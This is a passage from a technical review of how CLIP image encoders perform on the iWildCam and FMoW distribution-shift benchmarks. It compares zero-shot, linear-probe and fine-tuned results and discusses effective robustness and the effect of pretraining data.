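| Probe, 30% of labels | 32.5 | 21.8 | 10.7 | 67% |
| Probe, all labels | 35.6 | 23.5 | 12.1 | 66% |

The weakest probe was trained on the ID cameras and lost accuracy at new ones, but its gap is only 3.8 points. So a gap of that size at a score of 15 or 20 is not evidence of robustness.

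Low scores leave less room for a drop, but they can't alone explain the even zero-shot results, because ViT-L/14@336px scores slightly higher at new cameras. If it lost a third of its score there, as the probe with all labels does, it would fall from 15.1 to about 10, but it scores 15.5. The better explanation is that the zero-shot model wasn't trained on the ID cameras, though its low score makes the evenness look more impressive than it is.

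The probes also show that the evenness depends on the classifier rather than the representation. The rows in the table share a frozen encoder and differ only in the classifier, so training a classifier on particular cameras is enough to open a 12-point gap. On FMoW, where the ID test set contains no places from the training set, the probe's gap is much smaller. When trained on all the labels, the probe has an average accuracy of 43.2% on the earlier years and 40.4% on the later ones.

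For someone who needs to identify animals at a new camera, the OOD score matters more than the gap. The probe trained on 3% of the labels loses 3.8 points at new cameras, but its score there is still more than twice the zero-shot score.

### Empty frames, small animals and views from above

Empty frames make up about a third of iWildCam and probably account for many of zero-shot CLIP's errors. If the share is similar in the OOD test set, always answering "empty" would be right about 33% of the time, while Chi and colleagues' ViT-B/16 is right 14.9% of the time. Even if all the model's correct answers were on empty frames, it would still have labeled more than half of the empty frames as animals. That would be nearly 8,000 photographs, or an average of about 44 for each of the 181 animal labels.

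Each empty frame labelled as an animal counts as a false positive for that animal, so these errors lower macro F1 far more than the score of the "empty" class alone would suggest. Suppose a species appears in 20 photographs and the model recognises 15 of them. With no false positives, its F1 score is 85.7. If the model also labels 44 empty frames as that species, the score drops to 38.0.

Zero-shot CLIP scores low on iWildCam partly because it has no information about how common each class is. It compares an image with 182 captions and gives "empty" no more weight than a species with three photographs in the whole dataset. Any classifier trained on iWildCam labels learns these frequencies, which helps at new cameras too, since they also take many empty pictures. Captions are also a poor fit for "empty", because people who post photographs online usually describe what is in them and seldom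 mention that an animal is missing.

Animals that are far away or photographed at night present a different difficulty. ViT-B/32 divides a 224-pixel-wide image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and a distant agouti 30 pixels wide could fit inside one patch. ViT-B/16 uses a 14 by 14 grid, and ViT-L/14@336px uses a 24 by 24 grid. Scores rise in that order, but the rise can't be attributed to finer detail because the encoders also differ in size and the papers may differ in their prompts. Testing the effect of detail would require scores broken down by the animal's size in the image and the time of day.

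The overhead viewpoint is a likely cause of CLIP's low accuracy on FMoW, since most web photographs of shopping malls are taken from the ground. The DomainNet results make this plausible. DomainNet's six styles share the same 345 category names, so the text encoder produces the same class vectors for line drawings as for photographs. Unfamiliar images alone can therefore push CLIP's accuracy below 15%, even when the class names are ordinary words.

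### Names and prompts

Class names can also lower zero-shot scores. The text encoder produces different vectors for "ocelot" and the scientific name, *Leopardus pardalis*. If web captions rarely contain one of these names, training did little to place that name's vector near pictures of ocelots. FMoW has a milder version of this problem with labels such as "single-unit home", a planner's term that few people would use in a caption.

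Wortsman and colleagues measured a similar effect on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. With the same model and images, replacing the ImageNet class names with ObjectNet's own names raised zero-shot accuracy by 2.3 points. The gain could be larger for wildlife, because an animal's common and scientific names differ more than two names for a household object do, but this is a guess.

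If the scores are low mainly because class names are rare in the pretraining captions, species with frequently mentioned names should have much higher F1 scores than species whose names hardly occur. A direct test would count how often each class name appears in the captions and compare the counts with the per-class scores. The averages in the table above can't distinguish this explanation from the others, since a rare species is likely to have few captions, few web photographs and few test images.

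Chi and colleagues offer evidence about the wording around the name. They suspected that some templates place the class vectors too close together, which makes the classes hard to tell apart. Their measure of crowding is

$$
U = \sum_{i \neq j} e^{-2\lVert t_i - t_j \rVert^2},
$$

where $t_i$ is the text vector of class $i$. Two classes with identical vectors contribute 1 to the sum, and two classes whose vectors are at right angles contribute about 0.02. The method starts with the template that has the lowest $U$. It then goes through the remaining templates in order and keeps each one only if averaging it in lowers $U$ further. The selection requires no images. The candidates were CLIP's 80 ImageNet templates for iWildCam and 14 satellite templates for FMoW.

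Compared with averaging all the templates, this selection raised OOD macro F1 on iWildCam from 33.6 to 35.2 and worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 40.1% to 40.9%. The gain on DomainNet was 0.3 points. These figures come from a larger system that Chi and colleagues trained on labelled data. Such training can partly correct for bad prompts, so prompts may matter more for a purely zero-shot model. But these results don't suggest that better templates alone would bring zero-shot CLIP near the trained baselines.

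A more radical change is to replace the class name with a description. *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (2023) introduces WildMatch, which uses one model to describe the animal in a photograph and a language model to match that description to a written knowledge base of species. It does far better than simple zero-shot baselines. But WildMatch also trains the first model to pick out details of animals, so it changes what information the system extracts from the image as well as how it represents the classes. It also needs much more computing power than a conventional classifier.

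### Missing features or misplaced class vectors

Linear probes distinguish these possibilities more clearly because they replace the text-based classifier and leave the image encoder unchanged. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' probe raised ViT-B/32's average accuracy on FMoW's OOD test set from 17.8% to 40.4%, and its OOD macro F1 on iWildCam from 6.6 to 23.5. Much of the information needed for both tasks was therefore already in the image vectors, but the classifier built from class names did not use it.

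The probe needs few labels to outperform zero-shot classification from the class names. With 3% of the FMoW training set, about 2,300 images or 37 per category, it reached 30.8% on the OOD test set. With the same share of iWildCam, about 3,900 photographs, it reached an OOD macro F1 of 15.9.

The iWildCam result calls for more caution than the FMoW one, because some of the improvement comes from learning how common each class is, which is unrelated to feature quality. On the ID test set, the probe can also use familiar backgrounds. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also trained a probe on a vision-only ViT-B/32, and it scored 35.1 ID, nearly the same as CLIP's 35.6. At new cameras, where familiar backgrounds don't help, CLIP's lead was clearer, at 23.5 to 19.7. The OOD scores of all the probes may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the best OOD performance.

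Chi and colleagues addressed the mismatch by changing the image vectors instead. They kept the class vectors fixed, trained a small second image network, and added its output to that of CLIP's frozen encoder. This raised OOD macro F1 on iWildCam from 9.7 to 22.8 and worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 14.5% to 28.3%. So changing either the class vectors or the image vectors can improve the match. But the second network could also have learned features that CLIP lacks, so this experiment is weaker evidence about what the original encoder contains.

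Zero-shot scores can be a good guide for choosing between encoders and still greatly understate what each encoder represents about satellite images. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for comparing pretraining datasets, has a suite of 38 tasks that includes three WILDS datasets. It reports that models rank almost identically by zero-shot performance and by linear probe, with a correlation above 0.99. This is compatible with the large difference between probe and zero-shot scores, because a ranking doesn't measure how far each encoder's zero-shot score falls below its probe score.

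The frozen features also limit performance on FMoW. Full fine-tuning brought the same ViT-B/32 model to 55.6% on the OOD test set, 15.2 points above the probe, so the frozen encoder either lacked some useful information or encoded it in a form that a linear classifier could not use. On iWildCam, full fine-tuning reached an OOD macro F1 of 25.4, only 1.9 points above the probe, which is barely more than the variation between runs.

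## What full fine-tuning changes: higher scores and a wider gap

Full fine-tuning raises CLIP's scores on both in-distribution (ID) and shifted data in iWildCam and FMoW, but the ID scores rise much more. Wortsman and colleagues tested ViT-L/14@336px before and after training on each dataset. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports the same comparison for ViT-B/16, with fine-tuned scores taken from Kim and colleagues' paper on StarFT, another training method.

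| Encoder | Dataset | ID, zero-shot | ID, fine-tuned | OOD, zero-shot | OOD, fine-tuned | Gap, zero-shot | Gap, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14@336px | iWildCam | 15.1 | 52.1 | 15.5 | 39.9 | −0.4 | 12.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | iWildCam | 8.7 | 47.2 | 11.0 | 35.6 | −2.3 | 11.6 |
| ViT-L/14@336px | FMoW | 28.0 | 73.3 | 23.8 | 46.0 | 4.2 | 27.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | FMoW | 20.4 | 68.6 | 18.7 | 40.2 | 1.7 | 28.4 |

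The iWildCam scores are macro F1. The FMoW scores are average accuracy for ID and worst-region accuracy for OOD, so the last two columns mix two metrics for FMoW.

Full fine-tuning on iWildCam raises the ID score more than the OOD score, so the gap between them widens. For ViT-L/14@336px, the ID score rises by 37.0 points and the OOD score by 24.4, which widens the gap by 12.6 points, from −0.4 to 12.2. For ViT-B/16, the gains are 38.5 and 24.6 points. In both cases, about two-thirds of the ID gain carries over to new cameras.

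At new cameras, fine-tuning raises the score to 2.6 times the zero-shot score for the larger encoder and 3.2 times for the smaller one, so an ecologist with a new camera should prefer the fine-tuned model. But testing the larger model only at existing cameras would overstate how well it does at new ones, where its macro F1 would be about 40 rather than 52.1.

On FMoW, the OOD scores before and after fine-tuning both measure worst-region accuracy, so the 22.2-point rise for ViT-L/14@336px is meaningful. The size of the gap is less certain because the ID scores are averages. Worst-region accuracy can't exceed the average, so the gap in worst-region accuracy is at most 4.2 points before fine-tuning and at most 27.3 after it. The worst region of Koh and colleagues' baseline was 1.4 points below its average on the ID set. If the same is true of fine-tuned CLIP, its gap in worst-region accuracy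 is about 26 points. Much of that loss may be confined to Africa, because the baseline's average accuracy fell by only 6.7 points between the ID and OOD periods.

Scores from other papers are not always comparable with those in this table. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports results for four fine-tuned CLIP encoders on both datasets, but it measures accuracy instead of macro F1 on iWildCam. It also describes a training set of about 201,399 photographs from 323 locations, much larger than the WILDS training set.

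### Why the OOD score falls on ImageNet

When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the same encoder on ImageNet, its average accuracy across five shifted test sets fell by 4.7 points, but the change varied widely from one set to another.

| Test set | Content | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | photographs like those in training | 76.6 | 86.2 | +9.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | a reproduction of the ImageNet test set | 70.5 | 76.8 | +6.3 |
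| ImageNet Sketch | sketches | 60.9 | 57.9 | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | objects in varied scenes and positions | 68.5 | 63.3 | −5.2 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 89.0 | 79.8 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 77.6 | 65.4 | −12.2 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | | 73.3 | 68.6 | −4.7 |

One reason for the difference from iWildCam and FMoW is that zero-shot CLIP had much more to lose on ImageNet. Let $z$ be a model's OOD accuracy before fine-tuning. Suppose that training corrects a share $c$ of its errors and spoils a share $d$ of its correct answers. The accuracy then changes by

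$$
\Delta = c\,(1-z) - d\,z .
$$

The same values of $c$ and $d$ can lower one score and raise another. If both are 10%, training from the ImageNet average of 73.3% corrects 2.7% of all images and spoils 7.3%, for a net loss of 4.7 points after rounding. This matches the measured change, but so would many other pairs of values. From the zero-shot OOD score of 23.8% on FMoW, the same rates produce a gain of 5.2 points.

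The actual gain on FMoW was 22.2 points, so fine-tuning must have corrected far more than 10% of the errors. In the region where the zero-shot model did worst, it must have corrected at least 29% of them, even if it spoiled no correct answers. The formula doesn't apply exactly to iWildCam, which is scored by macro F1 rather than by the share of images classified correctly, but the zero-shot score there was only 15.5, so it also had little room to fall.

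Fine-tuning can also raise accuracy on a shifted set where the zero-shot score is already high. Fine-tuning ViT-L/14@336px on CIFAR-10 raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set, from 92.5% to 95.9%. Accuracy also rose on ImageNet-V2, another reproduction, but on none of the other four shifted ImageNet sets. What a model learns from the labels presumably applies to a reproduction almost as well as to the original. Labelled photographs probably help much less with sculptures and drawings.

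New cameras in iWildCam seem to lie between these cases. Their backgrounds are unfamiliar, but they show known species in the same kind of picture and also take many empty frames. A model that learns to recognise a grey, blurred ocelot at one camera can use some of that knowledge at another.

The ImageNet results also vary between pretrained models. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ALIGN, an image-text model similar to CLIP but with different pretraining data, and its average accuracy on the five shifted sets rose slightly, from 74.6% to 75.0%. A larger image model pretrained on JFT, a set of 300 million labelled images, improved from 65.3% to 69.8%. CLIP's ViT-B/16 started lower than both, at 58.1%, and still fell to 53.8%, so the starting score can't be the whole explanation. The training settings also differed, and they matter a great deal on ImageNet.

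### Gains and losses in one score

Each comparison uses the same pretrained checkpoint before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning must have caused the change in scores, not differences in architecture or pretraining data. Fine-tuning changes several things at once, including the features, the classifier and the model's information about how common each class is, and the scores measure only the combined effect.

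Fine-tuning raised the OOD score on iWildCam by 24.4 points, but it may also have made the model get some examples wrong that it previously got right. For instance, a gain of 34.4 points combined with a loss of 10 would produce the same net change. The lower score on ImageNet shows that fine-tuning did cause some errors of this kind there.

The wider gap has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned the backgrounds at the training cameras, which raises the ID score without helping elsewhere. It may also have lost features that were useful at new cameras, which holds the OOD score down. The first explanation suggests training on photographs from more cameras, which would make backgrounds less useful as cues, and the second suggests making smaller changes to the weights, which would protect the original features.

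Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' linear probe had a gap of about 12 points on iWildCam even though its encoder was frozen, so a gap of that size can arise without any damage to the representation.

A more informative test would be to take the OOD photographs that zero-shot CLIP classifies correctly and count how many the fine-tuned model gets wrong. That would measure $d$ directly. To find out how much of the final score comes from CLIP's pretraining, researchers would need to compare CLIP with models pretrained on other data and fine-tuned in the same way.

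### Whether frozen features are enough

Comparing a linear probe with full fine-tuning shows how much a model gains from changing its features as well as its classifier. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for ViT-B/16 on FMoW and four other datasets. Its OOD test for FMoW uses only images from Africa in 2017, so it is similar but not identical to the worst-region test in WILDS. The ImageNet row below comes from Wortsman and colleagues and uses the same encoder.

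| Dataset | Shift | ID, probe | ID, full | OOD, probe | OOD, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | average of the five sets above | 79.9 | 81.3 | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Living-17 | other subtypes of the same animal groups | 97.8 | 98.1 | 86.2 | 82.8 |
| DomainNet | from sketches to photographs | 94.5 | 95.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| Camelyon | tissue slides from other hospitals | 96.1 | 99.5 | 92.6 | 95.7 |
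| Waterbirds | birds on unusual backgrounds | 96.6 | 97.7 | 60.4 | 71.9 |
| FMoW | Africa in 2017 | 47.2 | 70.1 | 29.0 | 40.7 |

On ImageNet and Living-17, whose training images are ordinary photographs of objects and animals, the probe is nearly as good as full fine-tuning on ID data and better on OOD data. On FMoW, full fine-tuning beats the probe by 22.9 points ID and 11.7 OOD. No other dataset in the table has an ID difference above 3.4 points, so the frozen features are much less suited to satellite images than to the other tasks.

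On FMoW, the probe's score drops 18.2 points from ID to OOD, and the fully fine-tuned model's score drops 29.4 points. The probe has the smaller gap, but it scores lower in Africa. The two models lose similar proportions of their accuracy, since the probe keeps 61% of its ID score and the fully fine-tuned model keeps 58%.

Waterbirds is relevant to iWildCam because both involve misleading backgrounds. In the Waterbirds training data, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and the OOD set breaks this link. In this experiment, the fully fine-tuned model did 11.5 points better on the OOD set than the probe, even though full fine-tuning can change the features to represent the background better, which might make the model rely on it more. Waterbirds has only two classes and two types of background, so it's a weak guide to a dataset with hundreds of cameras, but the result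 is a reason not to assume that frozen features protect against reliance on the background.

The direct evidence for iWildCam comes from Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' comparison on ViT-B/32. The last column below shows how much of the improvement over zero-shot CLIP the probe achieves alone.

| Dataset and OOD metric | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Share of the total gain reached by the probe |
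|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 90% |
| FMoW, average accuracy | 17.8 | 40.4 | 55.6 | 60% |

Full fine-tuning again raises the score by a large amount on FMoW, which agrees with the result from Kumar and colleagues. On iWildCam, the features learned in fine-tuning seem to add almost nothing to the score at unfamiliar cameras.

But the fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 in the iWildCam comparison may be weak. Koh and colleagues' older ResNet-50 scores 31.0 on the same test set, and the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 scores 35.6. ViT-B/32's coarser image patches could explain part of the difference from ViT-B/16, but poor training settings may also have contributed. If better settings raised ViT-B/32's score to 31, the probe's share of the gain would fall from 90% to 69%. Testing whether frozen features are nearly enough for iWildCam therefore requires a stronger encoder and a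 well-tuned full fine-tuning run.

### Learning rate and training length

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. By default, Wortsman and colleagues trained for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) with a maximum learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. They also varied these settings for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet.

After 10 epochs, models fine-tuned with learning rates of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-6}$ differed by 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as 8 points on shifted data. Raising the rate from $10^{-7}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy on shifted data by 8. Someone who chose the learning rate by in-distribution accuracy alone would get a model that does worse under shift.

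These differences are large enough to turn the ImageNet model's loss of accuracy under shift into a gain. ViT-B/16 averages 58.1% on the five shifted sets before fine-tuning and 53.8% after fine-tuning with the default settings. A model 8 points better would score about 62%, above zero-shot CLIP. The learning rate may also help explain why ALIGN and the JFT model did not lose accuracy under shift, since Wortsman and colleagues trained both with a maximum rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, one-sixth of CLIP's.

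A comparison between papers supports this. Wortsman and colleagues and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* both list a fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with an ImageNet accuracy of 81.3%. On the four shifted sets that both papers use (all but ObjectNet), the zero-shot average is about 59.5%. The first fine-tuned model averages 54.9%, a loss of more than 4 points, and the second averages 59.1%, almost no loss. The larger ViT-L/14 in the sparse autoencoder paper did lose accuracy under shift, from 72.0% to 65.2%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet therefore commonly lowers accuracy under shift, but the size of the fall depends on how researchers train the model as well as on CLIP's features.

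Wortsman and colleagues ran the learning-rate experiment only on ImageNet, and the result may not carry over to iWildCam and FMoW. A very low learning rate keeps the model close to zero-shot CLIP, which is useful if zero-shot CLIP scores 73% on shifted data but much less useful if it scores 15.5. Training too little may therefore be a greater risk on iWildCam and FMoW than training too much.

### The choice of optimiser

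An optimiser is the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Kumar and colleagues compared two common optimisers, SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and AdamW. Leaving out some corrections for the first training steps, their updates are

$$
\text{SGD:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m
\qquad\qquad
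\text{AdamW:}\quad \theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} .
$$

Here $\theta$ is a weight, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running combination of recent gradients, and $v$ is a running average of their squares. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of a slight pull on the weights towards zero, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

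The division by $\sqrt{v}$ matters when some layers have much larger gradients than others. Suppose the gradient stays at 5 for one weight and at 1 for another. SGD moves the first weight five times as far as the second, while AdamW moves both by about the same amount. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, has gradients about five times as large as those of the other layers at the start of fine-tuning. SGD therefore changes either this layer too much or the others too little.

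To test whether this caused SGD's lower scores, Kumar and colleagues froze the first layer, which contains less than 1% of the weights, and trained the rest with SGD. They tried six learning rates for each method and chose the one with the highest ID validation accuracy.

| Encoder | Training | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD (Africa 2017) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | SGD | 67.0 | 37.3 | 29.7 |
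| ViT-B/16 | AdamW | 70.1 | 40.7 | 29.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | SGD, first layer frozen | 70.0 | 40.2 | 29.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | SGD | 69.0 | 41.0 | 28.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | AdamW | 74.5 | 48.3 | 26.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | SGD, first layer frozen | 74.5 | 49.9 | 24.6 |

Freezing the first layer brought SGD almost level with AdamW for ViT-B/16 and slightly above it on OOD data for ViT-L/14. When the same layer was frozen under AdamW, the OOD score of ViT-B/16 stayed at 40.7, as we would expect if AdamW already avoided excessive changes to that layer. This experiment is better evidence about cause than a before-and-after comparison because it changes only one part of the training.

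For ViT-B/16 on FMoW, AdamW improves the ID and OOD scores by about the same amount, so the gap stays close to 30 points. For ViT-L/14, the gap shrinks by 1.8 points with AdamW and by 3.4 with the frozen layer. Kumar and colleagues repeated their runs only for ViT-B/16, where the 90% confidence intervals for OOD accuracy were ±0.3 to ±1.1 points, so the changes in the ViT-L/14 gap may be partly due to chance.

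The optimiser had a much larger effect on DomainNet. Replacing SGD with AdamW raised ViT-L/14's ID accuracy on sketches from 84.3% to 96.9%, and its OOD accuracy on photographs from 60.8% to 93.8%. CLIP probably saw vast numbers of photographs in pretraining, so fine-tuning on sketches with poorly chosen settings could make it much worse at classifying photographs. It was less accurate on satellite images of Africa to begin with, so it had less accuracy to lose. This fits the explanation for the opposite results on ImageNet and FMoW.

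Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on FMoW in more than a dozen ways, including with other optimisers and with methods that train the classification head first, and their OOD scores ranged from 37.1% to 41.8%. Zero-shot CLIP with the same encoder has a worst-region accuracy below 19%, so the gain from fine-tuning on FMoW doesn't depend on choosing one particular method. It also doesn't depend on starting from the zero-shot classifier, since Kumar and colleagues started from a random classification head and their AdamW scores are close to the 68.6 and 40.2 in the first table.

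### Training with few labels

A small fraction of the labels can bring much of the improvement on shifted data. When Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained linear probes on 3% of the labels, they got 55% of the full training set's OOD gain on iWildCam and 58% on FMoW. The remaining iWildCam labels raised the ID score about twice as much as the OOD score.

On tasks where zero-shot CLIP is already strong, training on a few labeled examples can give lower accuracy than using none. Wortsman and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 examples per class for seven datasets, including ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a set of car models. Zero-shot CLIP had higher average accuracy than the classifiers trained on one example per class, but they overtook it with more examples. Trained classifiers probably need few examples to overtake zero-shot CLIP on iWildCam and FMoW, where its scores are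 much lower, but the smallest training subset in Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' experiments contains thousands of images, which is too large to test this.

The results also depend on how the training set was reduced. A random 3% of iWildCam still contains an average of 16 photographs per training camera, so it covers a wide range of backgrounds. An ecologist starting a new project is more likely to have thousands of photographs from five or ten cameras, and a classifier trained on those could do much worse at new locations. Measuring this would require varying the number of cameras while keeping the number of labelled photographs fixed.

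## Comparisons across many models and pretraining datasets

Fine-tuned CLIP scores about 12 points lower at new cameras than at familiar ones. Whether that is a large loss depends on how much other models with similar ID scores lose. *Accuracy on the Line* provides this comparison for both datasets by training a large and varied set of classifiers, testing each one on the ID and OOD sets, and plotting the two scores against each other. Models with higher ID scores usually had higher OOD scores too, and the points lay near a straight line.

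### Fitted lines on iWildCam and FMoW

The points form a straight line only on a suitable scale. A percentage has to stop at 0 and 100, so two percentages can follow a straight line only over a limited range. The researchers therefore converted each score $p$ to its probit, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1, and that of 97.7% is about 2. On this scale, going from 84% to 97.7% is as big a step as going from 50% to 84%. The fitted trend is

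$$
\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD score}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID score}) + b ,
$$

with a slope $a$ and an offset $b$ for each dataset. It is very similar to the logit form of the baseline trend.

The quality of the fit is measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD probits that the line accounts for.

| Models | Number in the fit | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned | 66 | 0.881 |
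| iWildCam, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |
| FMoW, neural networks and older methods | 162 | 0.984 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |

The FMoW models range from random forests on raw pixels to modern neural networks. The fit is equally tight for average and worst-region OOD accuracy, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 for both.

On iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet lie on a higher line than models trained from scratch. At the same ID score, the pretrained models do better at new cameras. This comparison is close to a controlled experiment, because the researchers trained ten network architectures both ways on the same photographs and tried the same learning rates and weight decays (weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training). The main difference was the starting weights, so pretraining very probably caused the higher line.

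On FMoW, pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy both in and out of distribution but left the models on the same line as those trained from scratch. Linear probes on CLIP didn't depart noticeably from that line either. *Accuracy on the Line* suggests an explanation for the difference from iWildCam but does not test it. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which may teach a network to ignore the viewpoint, and that would help when a wildlife camera is mounted at an unfamiliar angle. Satellite images are always taken from above, so this would help little on FMoW.

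The correlation along a line is weaker evidence about cause than the comparison between the two lines. It doesn't show that raising a particular model's ID score will raise its OOD score. In experiments on FMoW, however, the researchers varied the training settings, the number of epochs and the size of the training set (from 1,000 images upwards), and the models moved along the existing line. Better tuning or more data of the same kind should therefore raise both scores on FMoW without making a model more robust than its ID score predicts.

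The looser fits on iWildCam are partly due to the metric, macro F1. Many species have ten or fewer test photographs, and by the paper's method the F1 score of a class with ten photographs has a margin of error of about 31 points. If 100 classes all had that margin and their errors were independent, macro F1 would have a margin of about $31/\sqrt{100}$, or 3 points, so a single model can easily be a few points off the line by chance.

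### Working out effective robustness

This example calculates CLIP's effective robustness using an illustrative line with a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.42. The line is not one of the published fits. Its offset is chosen to make it pass through Koh and colleagues' ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, which scores 47.0 ID and 31.0 OOD. For the fine-tuned ViT-L/14@336px, the calculation has four steps.

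1. Convert its ID score of 52.1% to a probit, which gives 0.053.
2. Apply the line: $0.053 - 0.42 = -0.367$.
3. Convert the result back to a percentage: $\Phi(-0.367)$ is 35.7%. This is the OOD score expected of an ordinary model.
4. Subtract it from the measured OOD score: $39.9 - 35.7 = 4.2$ points.

The table repeats the calculation for two other CLIP models and for a flatter line through the same ResNet-50, with a slope of 0.8.

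| CLIP model | ID | OOD | Effective robustness, slope 1 | Effective robustness, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14@336px, zero-shot | 15.1 | 15.5 | +8.2 | +5.1 |
| ViT-L/14@336px, fine-tuned | 52.1 | 39.9 | +4.2 | +5.2 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 47.2 | 35.6 | +4.4 | +4.5 |

Fine-tuning halves the larger model's effective robustness if the line has a slope of 1, but leaves it unchanged if the slope is 0.8. Zero-shot CLIP scores far below the ResNet-50, so its expected score depends heavily on how the line continues at low scores. Whether fine-tuning on iWildCam appears to destroy or preserve effective robustness therefore depends on the fit in that range.

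The gap also normally widens for any model as its ID score rises along the line. With a slope of 1, the expected gap is about 8 points at an ID score of 15 and about 16 points at an ID score of 50.

### Why scores might fall on a line

*Accuracy on the Line* explains the straight lines with a simple mathematical model. There are two equally common classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An image is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, and its ID accuracy is

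$$
\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert\,\sigma}\right).
$$

The shift changes the mean to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$ and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one. Putting the new values into the same formula and taking probits gives

$$
\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert} .
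$$

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so the last term is close to zero for every classifier trained only on ID data. These classifiers therefore lie close to a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, whatever the training method. If $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, for instance, those with an ID accuracy of 90% have an OOD accuracy of about 82%.

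Pretraining can break this rule. If the pretraining data contain information about $\Delta$, the weights may point partly in that direction, which makes the last term positive and puts the model above the line. In the researchers' simulation, adding training data from a distribution closer to the shifted one raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. By this reasoning, ImageNet would contain information about how wildlife cameras differ from one another but little about how satellite images change over the years. Real images are far from normally distributed, so this analysis offers a possible explanation for the two datasets but doesn't prove it.

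### Changing the pretraining data

ImageNet pretraining differs from training from scratch in many ways at once, including the size, labels and subject matter of the pretraining data. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied these properties separately. For each version of the pretraining data, they pretrained several standard networks for 90 epochs, fine-tuned them on iWildCam for up to 12, and fitted a line to the resulting ID and OOD scores. They compared the height of this line with those for ImageNet pretraining and training from scratch. Because they chose what went into each pretraining set, their results are stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of models available for download.

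Ramanujan and colleagues included models from different stages of fine-tuning in their fits, which would distort the lines if effective robustness changed during training. Andreassen and colleagues had earlier found that effective robustness was high in the middle of fine-tuning and lower at the end. Ramanujan and colleagues found no consistent trend across epochs on iWildCam, but they checked only networks pretrained on ImageNet, which start fine-tuning without a working classifier for iWildCam. Because zero-shot CLIP starts with one, the check doesn't rule out a decline for CLIP.

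**Number of images.** The researchers pretrained models on random subsets of ImageNet and of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs sorted by species. Smaller subsets gave lower lines. But pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth the size of the iWildCam training set, still put the fine-tuned models well above those trained from scratch. With 5,000 images, or five per class, the advantage disappeared.

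Ramanujan and colleagues tested how the detail of pretraining labels affects robustness by merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into broader ones, using a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Using 232 classes lowered robustness slightly. Robustness fell no further at 85 or 37 classes, but it dropped clearly again at 17. Even with only five classes, pretraining still made models much more robust than training from scratch. Merging iNaturalist's 5,089 classes into 13 also lowered robustness.

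Networks pretrained only on ImageNet's animal classes had slightly higher F1 scores on iWildCam than networks pretrained only on its object classes. Their effective robustness was about the same, even though iWildCam tests animal recognition. Each pretraining set had about 600,000 images. Some object photographs also contain animals, which could have blurred the comparison, but in a set of 20,000 ImageNet images with several labels each, only 1.1% had both an animal and an object label.

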